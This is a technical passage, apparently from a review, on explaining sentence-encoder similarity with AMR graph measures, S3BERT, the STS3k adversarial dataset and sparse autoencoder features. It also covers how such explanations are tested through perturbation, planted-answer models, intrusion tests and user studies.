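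CL-SR's score includes the adjustment, so the adjusted list is correct for CL-SR. SimLM's own similarity score does not include it. If another passage had the same two strengths, the vague feature would add about 30 times as much to the dot product as the specific one, but the adjusted list would omit the vague feature.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of a language model's tokens reflect real computations, such as tracking a token's position, and that removing them as noise would be a mistake too. If sentence encoders have such features, two texts may score as similar partly because of properties that have little to do with their subject.

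## Comparing meaning graphs, alone and combined with neural encoders

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) uses labels that linguists have already defined, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features get their names only after training, and some of those names are vague or wrong. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning, and a program compares two sentences by counting the matching parts of their graphs.

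### From a sentence to a graph

The nodes of an AMR graph stand for events and entities, and the edges for relations between them, such as who does something and to whom. In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues compare "Barack Obama holds a talk" with "Hillary Clinton holds a talk". In both graphs, the top node, or root, is hold-04. The number identifies one sense of "hold" in PropBank, a catalogue of verb senses and their roles. An edge named ARG0 leads from this node to the person who holds the talk, and one named ARG1 leads to the talk.

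A program can store such a graph as a list of short statements, or triples. These graphs have ten each:

| Statement | Obama sentence | Clinton sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the graph | hold-04 | hold-04 |
| Label of node h | hold-04 | hold-04 |
| Label of node p | person | person |
| Label of node n | name | name |
| Label of node t | talk-01 | talk-01 |
| ARG0 of h | p | p |
| ARG1 of h | t | t |
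| Name of p | n | n |
| First part of n | "Barack" | "Hillary" |
| Second part of n | "Obama" | "Clinton" |

The graph ignores differences in wording that don't affect who did what. "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger is bitten by the snake" should get the same graph.

### Matching two graphs

The node names h, p, n and t are arbitrary, and a parser may choose different ones for the other sentence. A program therefore has to work out which nodes correspond. Smatch, the standard measure for AMR graphs, uses the alignment of nodes that makes the most triples match. If M triples match and the graphs have Tₐ and T_b triples, the score is

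P = M/Tₐ, R = M/T_b, F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2M/(Tₐ + T_b)

In the example, eight of the ten triples match, so the score is 16/20 = 0.8, the overall similarity that Opitz and colleagues report.

The toolkit also scores 18 aspects of meaning separately by comparing only the relevant parts of the graphs. Named entities get 60 out of 100, which fits a count of five triples where three match (the person node, the name node and the edge between them) and the two parts of the name don't. The agent gets 71.43, or five matches out of seven, because that part of the graph also includes hold-04 and its ARG0 edge. Polarity, which covers negation, gets 100 because neither sentence contains a negation, so a perfect score can mean that an aspect is absent from both sentences.

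Finding the best alignment is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the graphs grow. The number of complete one-to-one alignments rises from 24 for two graphs with four nodes each to more than two quintillion for two graphs with 20 nodes each. Opitz (2023) points out in *SMATCH++* that the solvers in use gave no upper bound on the score, so a user couldn't tell whether a better alignment existed.

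The toolkit uses the SMATCH++ library, which treats alignment as an integer linear program. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if node i of one graph corresponds to node j of the other, and 0 otherwise. For two edges with the same label, let y be 1 if the nodes at both ends correspond. The solver then maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ + Σ y

where wᵢⱼ counts the labels and other properties that the two nodes share. Each node may have at most one partner, and y can be 1 only if both of the x values it depends on are 1.

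A solver can first allow fractions such as x = 0.5, which makes the problem much easier. The result is an upper bound on the number of matches, because every whole-number solution is still allowed. If the bound is 8.4 and the solver has found an alignment with eight matches, no better alignment exists. Opitz showed that optimal alignment is feasible in a standard evaluation, and developed a way to compress the graphs without losing information.

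Alignments that tie for the best score can support different explanations. The graphs of "The cat chases the dog" and "The dog chases the cat" have six triples each: the root, three labels and two edges. If the program aligns cat with cat and dog with dog, the root and labels match but the edges don't. If it aligns chaser with chaser and chased with chased, the root, the edges and the label of "chase" match but the animals don't. Both alignments score 4/6, or about 0.67, so the program could report the difference between the sentences as either a change of roles or a change of animals.

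### What the graphs miss

Smatch counts two labels as either the same or different. "The kitten chases the dog" and "The teapot chases the dog" each share five of six triples with "The cat chases the dog", so both score 0.83. "The young cat chases the dog" is closer in meaning to the kitten sentence than "The cat chases the dog" is, but its graph has two extra triples, so it scores only 0.71 against the kitten sentence.

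A measure called WWLKernel can match "kitten" with "young cat". It gives each node in the graphs a word vector, mixes in information from neighbouring nodes, and compares the results with a form of optimal transport. But the match still depends on distances between vectors that a person can't read.

AMR also leaves out part of a sentence's meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps in how AMR handles tense and scope, which determines what words such as "every" or "not" apply to. A graph without tense is the same for "The kitten drank milk" and "The kitten will drink milk".

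The parser, which is itself a neural network, also introduces errors. Most of the toolkit's parsers build on the language models BART or T5. The most accurate one has a Smatch score of 83.7 on a standard test, which measures how closely its graphs match graphs written by people. It may make more errors on unfamiliar kinds of text. A user can inspect a wrong graph, unlike an embedding, but can't see why the parser produced it.

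Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, measured how well such scores match human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 100 is perfect:

| Method | STS benchmark | SICK | Time for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 43.2 | 53.3 | Under a second |
| Shared node labels | 60.4 | 61.6 | 31 minutes |
| Smatch | 57.2 | 59.1 | 32 minutes |
| WWLKernel | 62.5 | 64.7 | 31 minutes |
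| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 83.1 | 78.9 | 1 second |

Counting shared node labels and ignoring edges worked better than Smatch, but WWLKernel, which also considers neighbouring nodes, did slightly better than both. Parsing took nearly all the time. On a newer graphics card, the toolkit's most accurate parser processes 17 sentences per second, so 1,000 pairs would take about two minutes.

Encoders have improved since then. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports 93.4 on the STS benchmark and 88.4 on SICK for an eight-billion-parameter encoder from the Qwen3 family. The best graph measure that Opitz and Frank tested, a simpler version of WWLKernel, reached 63.9 on the STS benchmark, about 30 points lower.

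Like matched statements, matching triples explain only their own score, not an encoder's.

### Training an encoder on graph measures

Opitz and Frank designed S3BERT to combine the accuracy of an encoder with the named aspects of the graphs. They started from all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and divided its 384 coordinates into 15 parts of 16 coordinates each, plus a residual part with the remaining 144. Each of the 15 parts has its own graph measure. Some measures compare whole graphs, as Smatch does, while others cover a single aspect, such as negation, named entities, quantifiers ("two" or "every") or semantic roles.

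Training adjusts the encoder's last two layers so that the cosine between two sentences' negation parts, for example, approaches the negation score of their graphs. If Fₖ and F′ₖ are part k of the two embeddings and Mₖ is the score from the graphs, the loss for one pair is

decomposition loss = (1/15) Σₖ [Mₖ − βₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ)]²

where βₖ is a learned number that adjusts the scale. A second loss keeps the overall score close to that of the original encoder, which stays unchanged:

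consistency loss = [cos_original(s, s′) − cos(s, s′)]²

The residual part has no graph measure, so it can hold any information that is needed for the overall score but not covered by the 15 measures.

Opitz and Frank trained S3BERT on 1.5 million pairs of similar sentences, along with unrelated pairs that they made by swapping one of the graphs. Parsing took about three weeks on one graphics card, and computing the measures took about three days. After training, the encoder needs neither a parser nor graphs and runs about as fast as the original.

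The change didn't reduce accuracy. The correlation with human ratings rose from 83.1 to 83.7 on the STS benchmark, a statistically significant gain, and from 78.9 to 79.1 on SICK. Without the consistency loss, the correlation fell to 51.7 on STS and 58.1 on SICK. The small gains may not come from the graphs' content, because other researchers have found that even uninformative parse graphs can improve a transformer's benchmark results.

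Some parts track their measures much better than others. Opitz and Frank compared each part's cosines with the graph scores on 2,500 new pairs of similar sentences. They also tried sorting the original encoder's coordinates into the best-fitting groups without any training. These are the correlations for eight of the 15 measures:

| Measure | Whole original embedding | Sorted original coordinates | S3BERT's part |
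|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 11.5 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Concepts (node labels) | 76.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Smatch | 64.6 | 57.9 | 68.2 |
| Verb senses | 46.0 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | −0.3 | 51.1 |
| Coreference | 23.2 | 13.6 | 43.3 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 3.4 | 33.0 |

The quantifier part tracks its measure closely, but the negation part does so only loosely. Dropping the consistency loss and giving the model the graphs instead of the sentences raised the figure for semantic roles to 83.0, but raised the figure for negation only to 35.5. The need to preserve the original scores is therefore not the main reason for the poor negation result.

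### How much the named parts explain

The parts' cosines are not their contributions to the overall score. Writing out the cosine of the full embeddings e and e′ gives

cos(e, e′) = Σₖ wₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ) + w_R cos(R, R′), with wₖ = ‖Fₖ‖‖F′ₖ‖ / (‖e‖‖e′‖)

where R and R′ are the residual parts and w_R is their weight, calculated in the same way. If all coordinates were about equally large, each named part would have a weight of 16/384, or about 0.04, and the residual a weight of 0.375.

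The original encoder gave "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" a similarity of 0.80, and S3BERT gave them 0.77. The concept part had a cosine of 0.90 and the negation part had −0.30. Opitz and Frank describe the negation part as pulling the score down, but its weight is 0.04, so a fall in its cosine from 1 to −0.30 would lower the total by only about 0.05. A chart of the 15 cosines therefore makes the negation look much more important to the score than it is. Multiplying each cosine by its weight would correct this, and the results would add up exactly to the total.

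In another pair, one sentence describes two cats looking at a window and the other describes a white cat looking out of a window. People rated the similarity at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original encoder gave 0.70 and S3BERT 0.72. Opitz and Frank suggest that the quantifier part, at −0.15, may explain the lower human rating. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain S3BERT's own score. The consistency loss pushes the total towards the original encoder's score, so if one part lowers the total, the others tend to raise it again.

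The semantic-role part fails on the kind of sentence where it would be most useful. "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo" had a cosine of 0.96 on this part and 0.99 overall, while people rated them 0.63. Correct AMR graphs would show the swapped roles. The coreference part did better with "The cat scratches itself" and "The cat scratches another cat", which had a cosine of 0.41 on that part and 0.78 overall.

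The residual, the part without a name, also contains most of the information that determines the score. On the STS benchmark, its cosine alone had a correlation of 99.3 with S3BERT's overall score and 83.3 with human ratings. Among the named aspects, the concept part came closest, with 88.3 and 73.8. The encoder could therefore rank sentence pairs almost as before without any of the named parts. This doesn't mean that the residual supplies 99% of the score, because the named parts tend to rise and fall with it.

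Opitz and colleagues mention another limit in their primer: only the similarity between two texts' parts is meaningful. Yes/no question embeddings can tell a reader something about a single text, but the 16 numbers in one sentence's negation part are as uninterpretable as the coordinates of an ordinary embedding.

### Measures that users define

The 2026 toolkit, XPLAINSIM, extends S3BERT's method to any measure that a program can compute for two texts. The user supplies text pairs and one or more measures, and the toolkit trains an encoder with a separate part for each measure. Opitz and colleagues illustrate this with the share of words two texts have in common and the similarity of their named entities, which they find with the language-processing library spaCy. A law firm could add a measure of how many cited statutes two judgments share.

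This removes the dependence on AMR and its parsers, and it lets users choose how they want to compare texts. A slow measure is acceptable because the toolkit computes it only for the training pairs. But a part can't be more meaningful than its measure, so if the statute measure misses citations in an unusual format, the encoder will learn the same mistakes. The three studies in the toolkit paper don't test the retraining module, so users should check how well each part tracks its measure on new pairs, as Opitz and Frank did. After retraining, users also have to re-embed every stored document.

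### Similarity and relatedness compared through graphs

Graph measures can also help explain how human ratings of similarity differ from ratings of relatedness. Opitz and colleagues parsed 1,371 sentence pairs from the STS benchmark, where people rated similarity, and 9,927 from SICK, where people rated relatedness. For each aspect of meaning, they calculated the correlation between the graph score and the ratings. They included only pairs whose graphs differed in that aspect, because a score of 100 often means that neither sentence contains that aspect.

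Differences in shared concepts were associated with lower ratings in both datasets. Differences in negation and named entities predicted similarity ratings better than relatedness ratings. This makes sense, since "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" are closely related despite their opposite meanings. Similarity was also more strongly associated with the patient (the person or thing that an action affects), and relatedness with the agent.

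The result for agents and patients is harder to interpret. SICK's sentences come from descriptions of pictures and videos, while the STS benchmark also includes news and forum posts. Agents and patients may play different parts in these texts, regardless of what people were rating. Collecting both kinds of rating for the same sentences would separate the effect of the texts from the effect of the rating.

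### A dataset in which shared words mislead

Graph measures do badly on the STS benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't test structure very well. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) found that averaging fixed word vectors, which ignores word order, reached a correlation of 0.806 with human ratings on the benchmark's image captions. They therefore wrote STS3k, a set of 2,800 pairs of single-clause sentences. After excluding inattentive participants, they had ratings from 501 people on a scale from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per pair. When they split the raters into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings, the reliability was 0.953.

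In 1,735 of the pairs, which Fodor and colleagues call adversarial, shared words are a poor guide to meaning. Many of these pairs swap words between roles, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". Some swap up to four elements. In others, one sentence has extra details. For example, "The plane crashed in the desert" is paired with a longer sentence about a cargo plane that crashed at night in a rocky desert near an oasis. People rated the pairs with extra details as more similar than those with swaps. The dataset contains no explicit negation.

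Fodor and colleagues also built two simple hybrids. VerbNet-CN sorts a sentence's words into eight roles, such as verb, agent, patient and location, and averages the fixed word vectors within each role. It then compares the two sentences role by role:

similarity = Σᵢ βᵢ cos(rᵢ, r′ᵢ)

Here rᵢ and r′ᵢ are the vectors for role i. Before normalization, the weights are 3 for the verb, 2 each for the agent, patient and theme, and 0.5 each for the other four roles. If "professor" and "student" have a cosine of 0.4 and "help" is the theme, the swapped sentences score (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 1)/9, or about 0.73, whereas averaging all the words gives 1. The whole difference comes from the agent and the patient. The other hybrid, AMR-CN, does much the same with positions in an AMR graph.

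The correlations with human ratings were:

| Model | STS captions | STS3k, ordinary pairs | STS3k, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.806 | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SentBERT, an encoder based on MPNet | 0.929 | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.923 | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent, an encoder trained on dictionary definitions | 0.903 | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| Smatch | 0.565 | 0.666 | 0.029 |
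| S3BERT | 0.931 | 0.865 | 0.122 |
| AMR-CN | 0.391 | 0.631 | 0.608 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.565 | 0.652 | 0.647 |

S3BERT did no better than ordinary encoders on the adversarial pairs, as expected from its results for the dog and the monkey. Smatch failed too, probably because it penalises extra details more than swapped roles. If the longer plane sentence adds ten triples to the shorter one's six, the pair scores 12/22, or 0.55, lower than the 0.67 for the cat and the dog.

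The hybrids have a large advantage, but only on some sentence pairs. VerbNet-CN scored far below the encoders on captions and on STS3k's ordinary pairs, and DefSent slightly outscored it across all of STS3k (0.701 against 0.672). Fodor and colleagues also corrected the parser's mistakes in VerbNet-CN's role labels by hand, which an automatic system couldn't do. They describe no such corrections for AMR-CN, so its score of 0.608 is better evidence that explicit roles help. Both hybrids are designed for simple sentences with one clause.

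Training largely removes the difference if the examples include adversarial pairs. After training on a random selection of STS3k pairs, SentBERT and VerbNet-CN both reached correlations of about 0.8 to 0.85 on the remaining pairs. When SentBERT trained only on ordinary pairs, its correlation on the adversarial ones rose from 0.17 to only 0.40, compared with 0.57 for VerbNet-CN. The encoder can learn to use roles, but it didn't learn to do so from examples in which shared words reliably indicated similarity.

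### Whether newer encoders close the gap

There seem to be no published STS3k results for encoders from 2025 and 2026, and high scores on the STS benchmark can't show whether these encoders still have the weakness. Related tests suggest that it persisted at least into 2025.

Li and colleagues used AMR to create such a test. Their system parses a sentence, changes one thing in the graph and has a neural model write a new sentence from the result. For example, it turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". Another model then checks that the new sentence contradicts the old one. In a sample of 200 pairs, two annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of cases. An encoder fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. Across 29 encoders, the failure rates were:

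| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Adding a negation | 29.2% |
| Swapping roles | 20.8% |
| Removing a detail | 10.3% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.7% |

This test is easier than STS3k in one respect, because an encoder only has to rank a contradiction below a paraphrase. Some paraphrases also share most of their words with the original. Even so, when the contradiction swapped roles, the encoders got the ranking wrong about one time in five.

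Many newer encoders start out as large language models, but these don't necessarily represent roles (who did what to whom) more strongly. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested BERT, GPT-2 and two models with seven and eight billion parameters. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version with the same meaning and with "The author saved the lawyer". People's similarity ratings reflected who saved whom, but the models' overall sentence vectors reflected grammatical form instead. Some attention heads did track the roles, but this information had little effect on the overall vectors. None of the four models had contrastive training, which might make roles affect the overall vectors more.

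*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) gives similar evidence for short phrases. Adding the vectors of two words, such as "red" and "ball", predicted the phrase's embedding nearly as well as the study's best method, which had to learn from examples. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) found that sums often predict sentence embeddings well too, though every encoder it compared deviated from them to some extent. A pure sum would give "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help" the same embedding, so an encoder can distinguish them only by deviating from the sum.

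The toolkit paper lists related work by other researchers, including methods for matching small knowledge graphs, the use of AMR to explain fact checks, and a 2025 measure of how close two first-order logic formulas are. All of these comparisons depend on translating sentences into graphs or formulas, and any mistake in the translation carries over into the explanation.

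## How explanations of similarity are tested

Researchers test explanations such as tables of word pairs or lists of features indirectly, because nobody knows in advance what the encoder computed. A reader can, by contrast, check an AMR graph against its sentence and see where the parser went wrong. The indirect tests measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

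### Adding up to the score

The simplest test, which can expose a bad method, compares the sum of an explanation's parts with the similarity score. Vasileiou and Eberle applied it to Hessian × Product, which multiplies each pair of input values by the second derivative of the score at that input. In 300 examples with SBERT, the method's totals had no clear relation to the values in the embeddings, whereas BiLRP's totals rose in line with them.

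A correct total is only weak evidence that the entries are right. If two four-word texts have a similarity score of 0.8, a program could get the total exactly right by assigning 0.05 to each of the 16 word pairs without examining the encoder, and the table would be worthless as an explanation.

Less obviously flawed explanations can have the same problem. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, explained the distances (1 minus the cosine) that the Universal Sentence Encoder gave to STS pairs. One of their methods alters the two sentences many times and fits the approximation

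distance ≈ (x − y)ᵀ A (x − y)

where x and y record which words each sentence contains. The matrix A holds a weight for every pair of words. "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" have a distance of 0.38. The shared words cancel out, so only "harp" and "keyboard" contribute. Each adds to the distance, and the term that combines the two takes some of it away, presumably because both are instruments.

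Ramamurthy and colleagues measured the average error of such approximations twice, first on the pair that each one was fitted to and then on a neighbouring pair from the test set:

| Method | Error on the same pair | Error on a neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|
| Their method with all word pairs | 0.001 | 0.245 |
| Their method with single words only | 0.077 | 0.257 |
| LIME | 0.169 | 0.462 |
| Joint Search LIME, designed for image search | 0.000 | 0.321 |

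Joint Search LIME matched the encoder's distances perfectly, but its explanations fit other pairs poorly. Ramamurthy and colleagues think it overfits because nothing constrains its weights. The second test, on other pairs, is strict because even the nearest pair may use quite different words. None of the methods did well on it.

### A model with a planted answer

Vasileiou and Eberle also created a case in which they knew what the correct explanation should be. They trained a BERT model to output the number of nouns and proper nouns that two STS sentences have in common. On test sentences, its outputs had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. A correct explanation should therefore give all the credit to pairs of identical nouns and none to pairs such as "the" and "the".

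They compared each explanation with the correct table by treating both as lists of numbers and taking the cosine. The average was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a plain comparison of token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. For scale, if two noun pairs are correct, a table that gives both full strength and four wrong pairs half strength would score 0.82.

Comparing token embeddings linked repeated words whether or not they were nouns. It still reached 0.67, so part of BiLRP's 0.81 may be easy to achieve. Hessian × Product concentrated more on nouns, but it gave many pairs large negative values.

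This is good evidence, though not proof, that BiLRP can find a kind of matching that a model has learned. Training a model to count nouns doesn't guarantee that it counts only nouns. The model could come close to the right number while giving some weight to other repeated words, and an accurate explanation would then score lower for including them. The test also covers only identical words, so it doesn't show whether BiLRP would find a link between "kitten" and "cat". Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge that the task lacks the complexity of real meaning. They didn't test integrated Jacobians on it.

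### Adding tokens in order of relevance

Perturbation tests use real encoders and real sentences. Vasileiou and Eberle start with a sequence of mask tokens and put the original tokens back, 4% at a time, beginning with those that the explanation ranks as most relevant. After each step, they measure the distance between the embedding of the partial text and that of the full one. A good ranking should reduce this distance quickly, which makes the area under the curve small. These are the areas for the STS test set:

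| Encoder | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP did best on every encoder, and its lead over each alternative was statistically significant. Its advantage over a random order was 24% for BERT and 16% for SBERT, but only 7% for SGPT. The other two methods were hardly better than a random order, and on BERT they were slightly worse.

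One weakness is that the partial texts are unlike the encoder's usual input. BERT was pretrained on sentences with some mask tokens, but not on sentences with nearly every word missing. SGPT has no mask token, so Vasileiou and Eberle filled its gaps with a token for a blank space. A sharp drop in the distance may partly be an effect of this unusual input. Training a sentence encoder with hidden tokens, as Madsen and colleagues did with their language model, would avoid this problem, but the new encoder's scores might differ from the ones the user wanted to explain.

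More seriously, this test doesn't examine pairs. To rank the tokens of one text, Vasileiou and Eberle add up each token's relevance over all the tokens of the other text. As with word-importance maps, tables that pair the words quite differently can have the same sums. They would then produce the same order and the same curve, although at most one of them can be right. A test of pairs would hide one token in each text, first separately and then together, and compare the four-term difference in scores with the table's entry.

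The test also measures the distance to the text's own embedding, not the change in the similarity score. For "A vet vaccinated the kitten on Monday" and "The shop opens on Monday", a faithful explanation would probably rank "Monday" first, because both sentences mention it. But restoring "vaccinated" first might bring the embedding closer to that of the full sentence than restoring "Monday" would, so the faithful explanation could score worse. Recording the similarity score at each step would remove this mismatch.

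### Predicting what the encoder will do

If an explanation reflects how an encoder works, it should help people predict the encoder's output. Park and colleagues gave six graduate students in machine learning a search query and two passages, along with the sparse-autoencoder features of each text. The students had to say which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Over 600 cases, they were right far more often than the 50% expected from guessing:

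| The two passages | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Both relevant, both in SimLM's first 1,000 results | 90.3% |
| Both relevant, only one in the first 1,000 | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant one in the first 1,000, a relevant one outside it | 92.1% |

Park and colleagues conclude that the features help people predict the rankings more accurately. But they report no control group that worked without the features, so the study can't show how much the features helped. The students could also read the query and both passages, and someone who picks the passage that answers the query better will often agree with a good search encoder, even without the features.

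The last row is the best evidence against this objection, because the relevant passage is the wrong choice in that row. But Park and colleagues counted every passage outside the official answers as irrelevant, and some of those passages may have been good answers.

The students may also have been able to choose a passage without reading the features' names. The worksheet highlighted features that the query shared with a passage and gave their strengths. In the printed example, a query about the weather in Jamaica has a strong feature for a tropical climate. That feature has a strength of 3.65 in one passage and 9.29 in the other, so a student could choose the second passage just by comparing the numbers. High accuracy would then show that the strengths of shared features predict SimLM's rankings, but not that the names are correct.

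A second task has the same weakness. The students saw a list of features and had to pick out the passage it described from a set of ten, which they did correctly 94.3% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so knowing the general topic was usually enough. In the printed example, the list fits a passage of medical questions, including one about sunburn on the forehead, but the list also contains features for llamas, bearded dragons and property foreclosure. Students can evidently identify the right passage even when several of the listed features are misleading.

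The missing control group matters because explanations often don't help. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit a classifier's inputs and see how its predictions and explanations changed. They then had to apply what they had learned by predicting its output on new examples, which made the task harder than the one Park and colleagues set. Their accuracy was only slightly better than guessing, and access to explanations didn't improve it, even for a linear model that adds up weights for words.

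Ramamurthy and colleagues ran a user study in which 41 people, most with a background in data science, engineering or business analytics, guessed whether the Universal Sentence Encoder had rated a pair of sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. The study used ten STS pairs and five explanation methods. Some explanations named important words, while others gave analogies, which are different pairs of sentences related in a similar way. For a pair about a harp and a keyboard, one analogy was a pair about playing hackysack and playing a keyboard, with a distance of 0.40.

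People did significantly better with the two new methods (analogies and the full matrix of word pairs) than with the three alternatives. With analogies, they were right more than 80% of the time. This study also had no condition without explanations. The word-based explanations included the approximation's estimate of the distance, which for the full matrix was almost identical to the encoder's. One participant complained that this type of explanation "tells you directly the option you should choose", and another admitted to following it because the task was to predict the model.

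The analogies revealed less, but participants saw the encoder's rating of each one. Ramamurthy and colleagues reply that always choosing the most common rating among the analogies would have been right only 40% of the time. That figure seems to combine three methods of choosing analogies, so it doesn't show how often choosing the most common rating would have been right with the best method.

*Why do These Match?* (2019) tested explanations of image similarity by asking people to guess which of two images a model considered the closer match to a third. It compared the guesses of people who saw explanations with those of a separate group who did not, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one version to the other. There seems to be no published study with such a control group in which people predict a text encoder's similarity scores.

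### Finding the intruder

Park and colleagues used an intrusion test to examine single features instead of scores. GPT-4.1 mini was shown the nine passages that activated a feature most strongly and one that didn't activate it, and had to identify the one that didn't. Its accuracy fell from 0.859 with an average of 32 active features per text to 0.764 with 128, while guessing would give 0.10.

A high score means that a feature's strongest passages have something in common that a language model can recognise. The test doesn't cover the many passages in which the feature is only weakly active, which may have little to do with its name. It also doesn't measure how much the feature contributes to any similarity score. Single coordinates of SimLM's embeddings reached 0.46, well above chance, so their most extreme passages often have something in common too.

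Choosing an autoencoder by this test alone would favour the version with 32 features, which was the worst at reproducing SimLM's search results. A poorly trained autoencoder can also produce coherent features. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as trained ones on another automatic test of interpretability.

### Agreement with people

Researchers can also ask people what the right explanation would be. Opitz and colleagues did this with translations in which linguists had already marked the corresponding words. They used English sentences paired with sentences in ten other languages, including Danish, Hungarian and Russian. For each pair, they computed a word-pair table with integrated Jacobians and turned it into a set of links.

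Precision is the share of these links that the linguists had also marked, and recall is the share of the linguists' links that the method found. The researchers tried two ways of choosing links. One keeps a link only if each word is the other's strongest match, while the other uses optimal transport. The results for three of the five models were:

| Model | Choice of links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
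|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 | Mutual best match | 0.775 | 0.477 | 0.591 |
| Multilingual E5 | Optimal transport | 0.668 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| Multilingual GTE | Mutual best match | 0.779 | 0.444 | 0.566 |
| Multilingual GTE | Optimal transport | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.637 |
| XLM-R, not trained as a sentence encoder | Mutual best match | 0.527 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| XLM-R, not trained as a sentence encoder | Optimal transport | 0.520 | 0.470 | 0.494 |

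Linking words by their position in the sentence gave an F1 of 0.253. The better encoders scored higher, so they have learned many correspondences between words, although their training never marked any. But the same XLM-R tables score 0.114 or 0.494 depending on how the links are chosen, a step that comes after the explanation.

An F1 of 0.638 is also hard to interpret as a measure of how good the explanations are. If a table links the English "dog" with the German word for "garden", the attribution method may have made a mistake, or the encoder may have matched those two words. In the second case, the table is faithful to the encoder but still lowers the score, because agreement with people measures how plausible an explanation is.

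Choosing a method by its plausibility can hide such faults. Suppose an encoder rates two hospital letters as similar mainly because they share an address at the top. Doctors asked to mark the reasons for the similarity would link the symptoms, so a method that also links the symptoms would score higher for plausibility than one that correctly links the addresses. The hospital would choose the first method and might not discover the fault until it used the encoder on letters from elsewhere. BiLRP was useful on the COVID-19 X-rays because it highlighted the printed text, which no doctor would have given as a reason.

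Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found signs of this conflict in models that judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. They compared three kinds of explanation, which highlighted single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases. They made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two models, two datasets and three ways of measuring importance.

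Pairs of phrases came closest to the links that people had marked. But they never came first when the researchers removed the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changed. Single tokens scored best in seven of those 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other five. Sun and colleagues suggest that phrases include words that make sense to people but don't affect the model. Phrase pairs did score best in seven of 12 comparisons when the researchers kept only the highlighted words and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Both tests treat the pairs as a plain set of words, so neither measures whether the links are right. The models also read both texts together, as a cross-encoder does, and the results may differ for bi-encoders.

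In the same study, Sun and colleagues used neural networks instead of people as predictors. They trained one network to predict the original model's output from the texts alone and others to predict it from the texts and explanations. Phrase pairs helped most in nine of the 12 comparisons and raised the F1 score by up to 7.9 points. The text-only network provides the control that Park and colleagues lacked, but a network may use information that people would overlook.

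Sun and colleagues argue that people can't judge faithfulness, and that researchers shouldn't show people explanations that fail a faithfulness test, because these may conceal a model's flaws and biases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third property alongside faithfulness and plausibility. A readable, persuasive explanation that doesn't match the model's decision process can give people unjustified confidence in its output.

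### Whether explanations help people with a task

Two studies of texts compared people with and without explanations, but neither tested explanations of an encoder's reasons. *Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity* (2016) turned links between segments of two headlines into simple sentences, such as a statement that "approve" and "approves" mean the same. Four native English speakers rated the similarity of 48 headline pairs. Their ratings correlated with the official ratings at 0.83 without explanations and at 0.92 with automatic ones.

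The improvement may have little to do with the links. In the printed example, the explanation begins with "They are very similar", which nearly gives away the official rating. Participants also rated the pairs without explanations first, so they had more practice by the time they rated the pairs with explanations. The paper calls the difference significant, but the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

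In a second experiment, four advanced learners of English judged whether a teacher had graded students' headlines fairly. The grades were the official similarity ratings. They accepted 77% of the grades without explanations, 83% with automatic explanations and 94% with explanations based on human annotations. Only the last gain was significant. Because the experiment included no deliberately wrong grades, it can't show whether the explanations helped the learners judge the grades or just made them more willing to agree.

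*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) reports a larger study, with 1,440 judgements of search results. Workers found relevant documents faster and more accurately when a short explanation appeared beside each result. But the researchers simulated both the search engine and the explanations, so the study did not test explanations of an encoder's judgements. It shows that searchers benefit from a good description of what a document offers, which can be written without access to the model that ranked it.

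### Comparing different kinds of explanation

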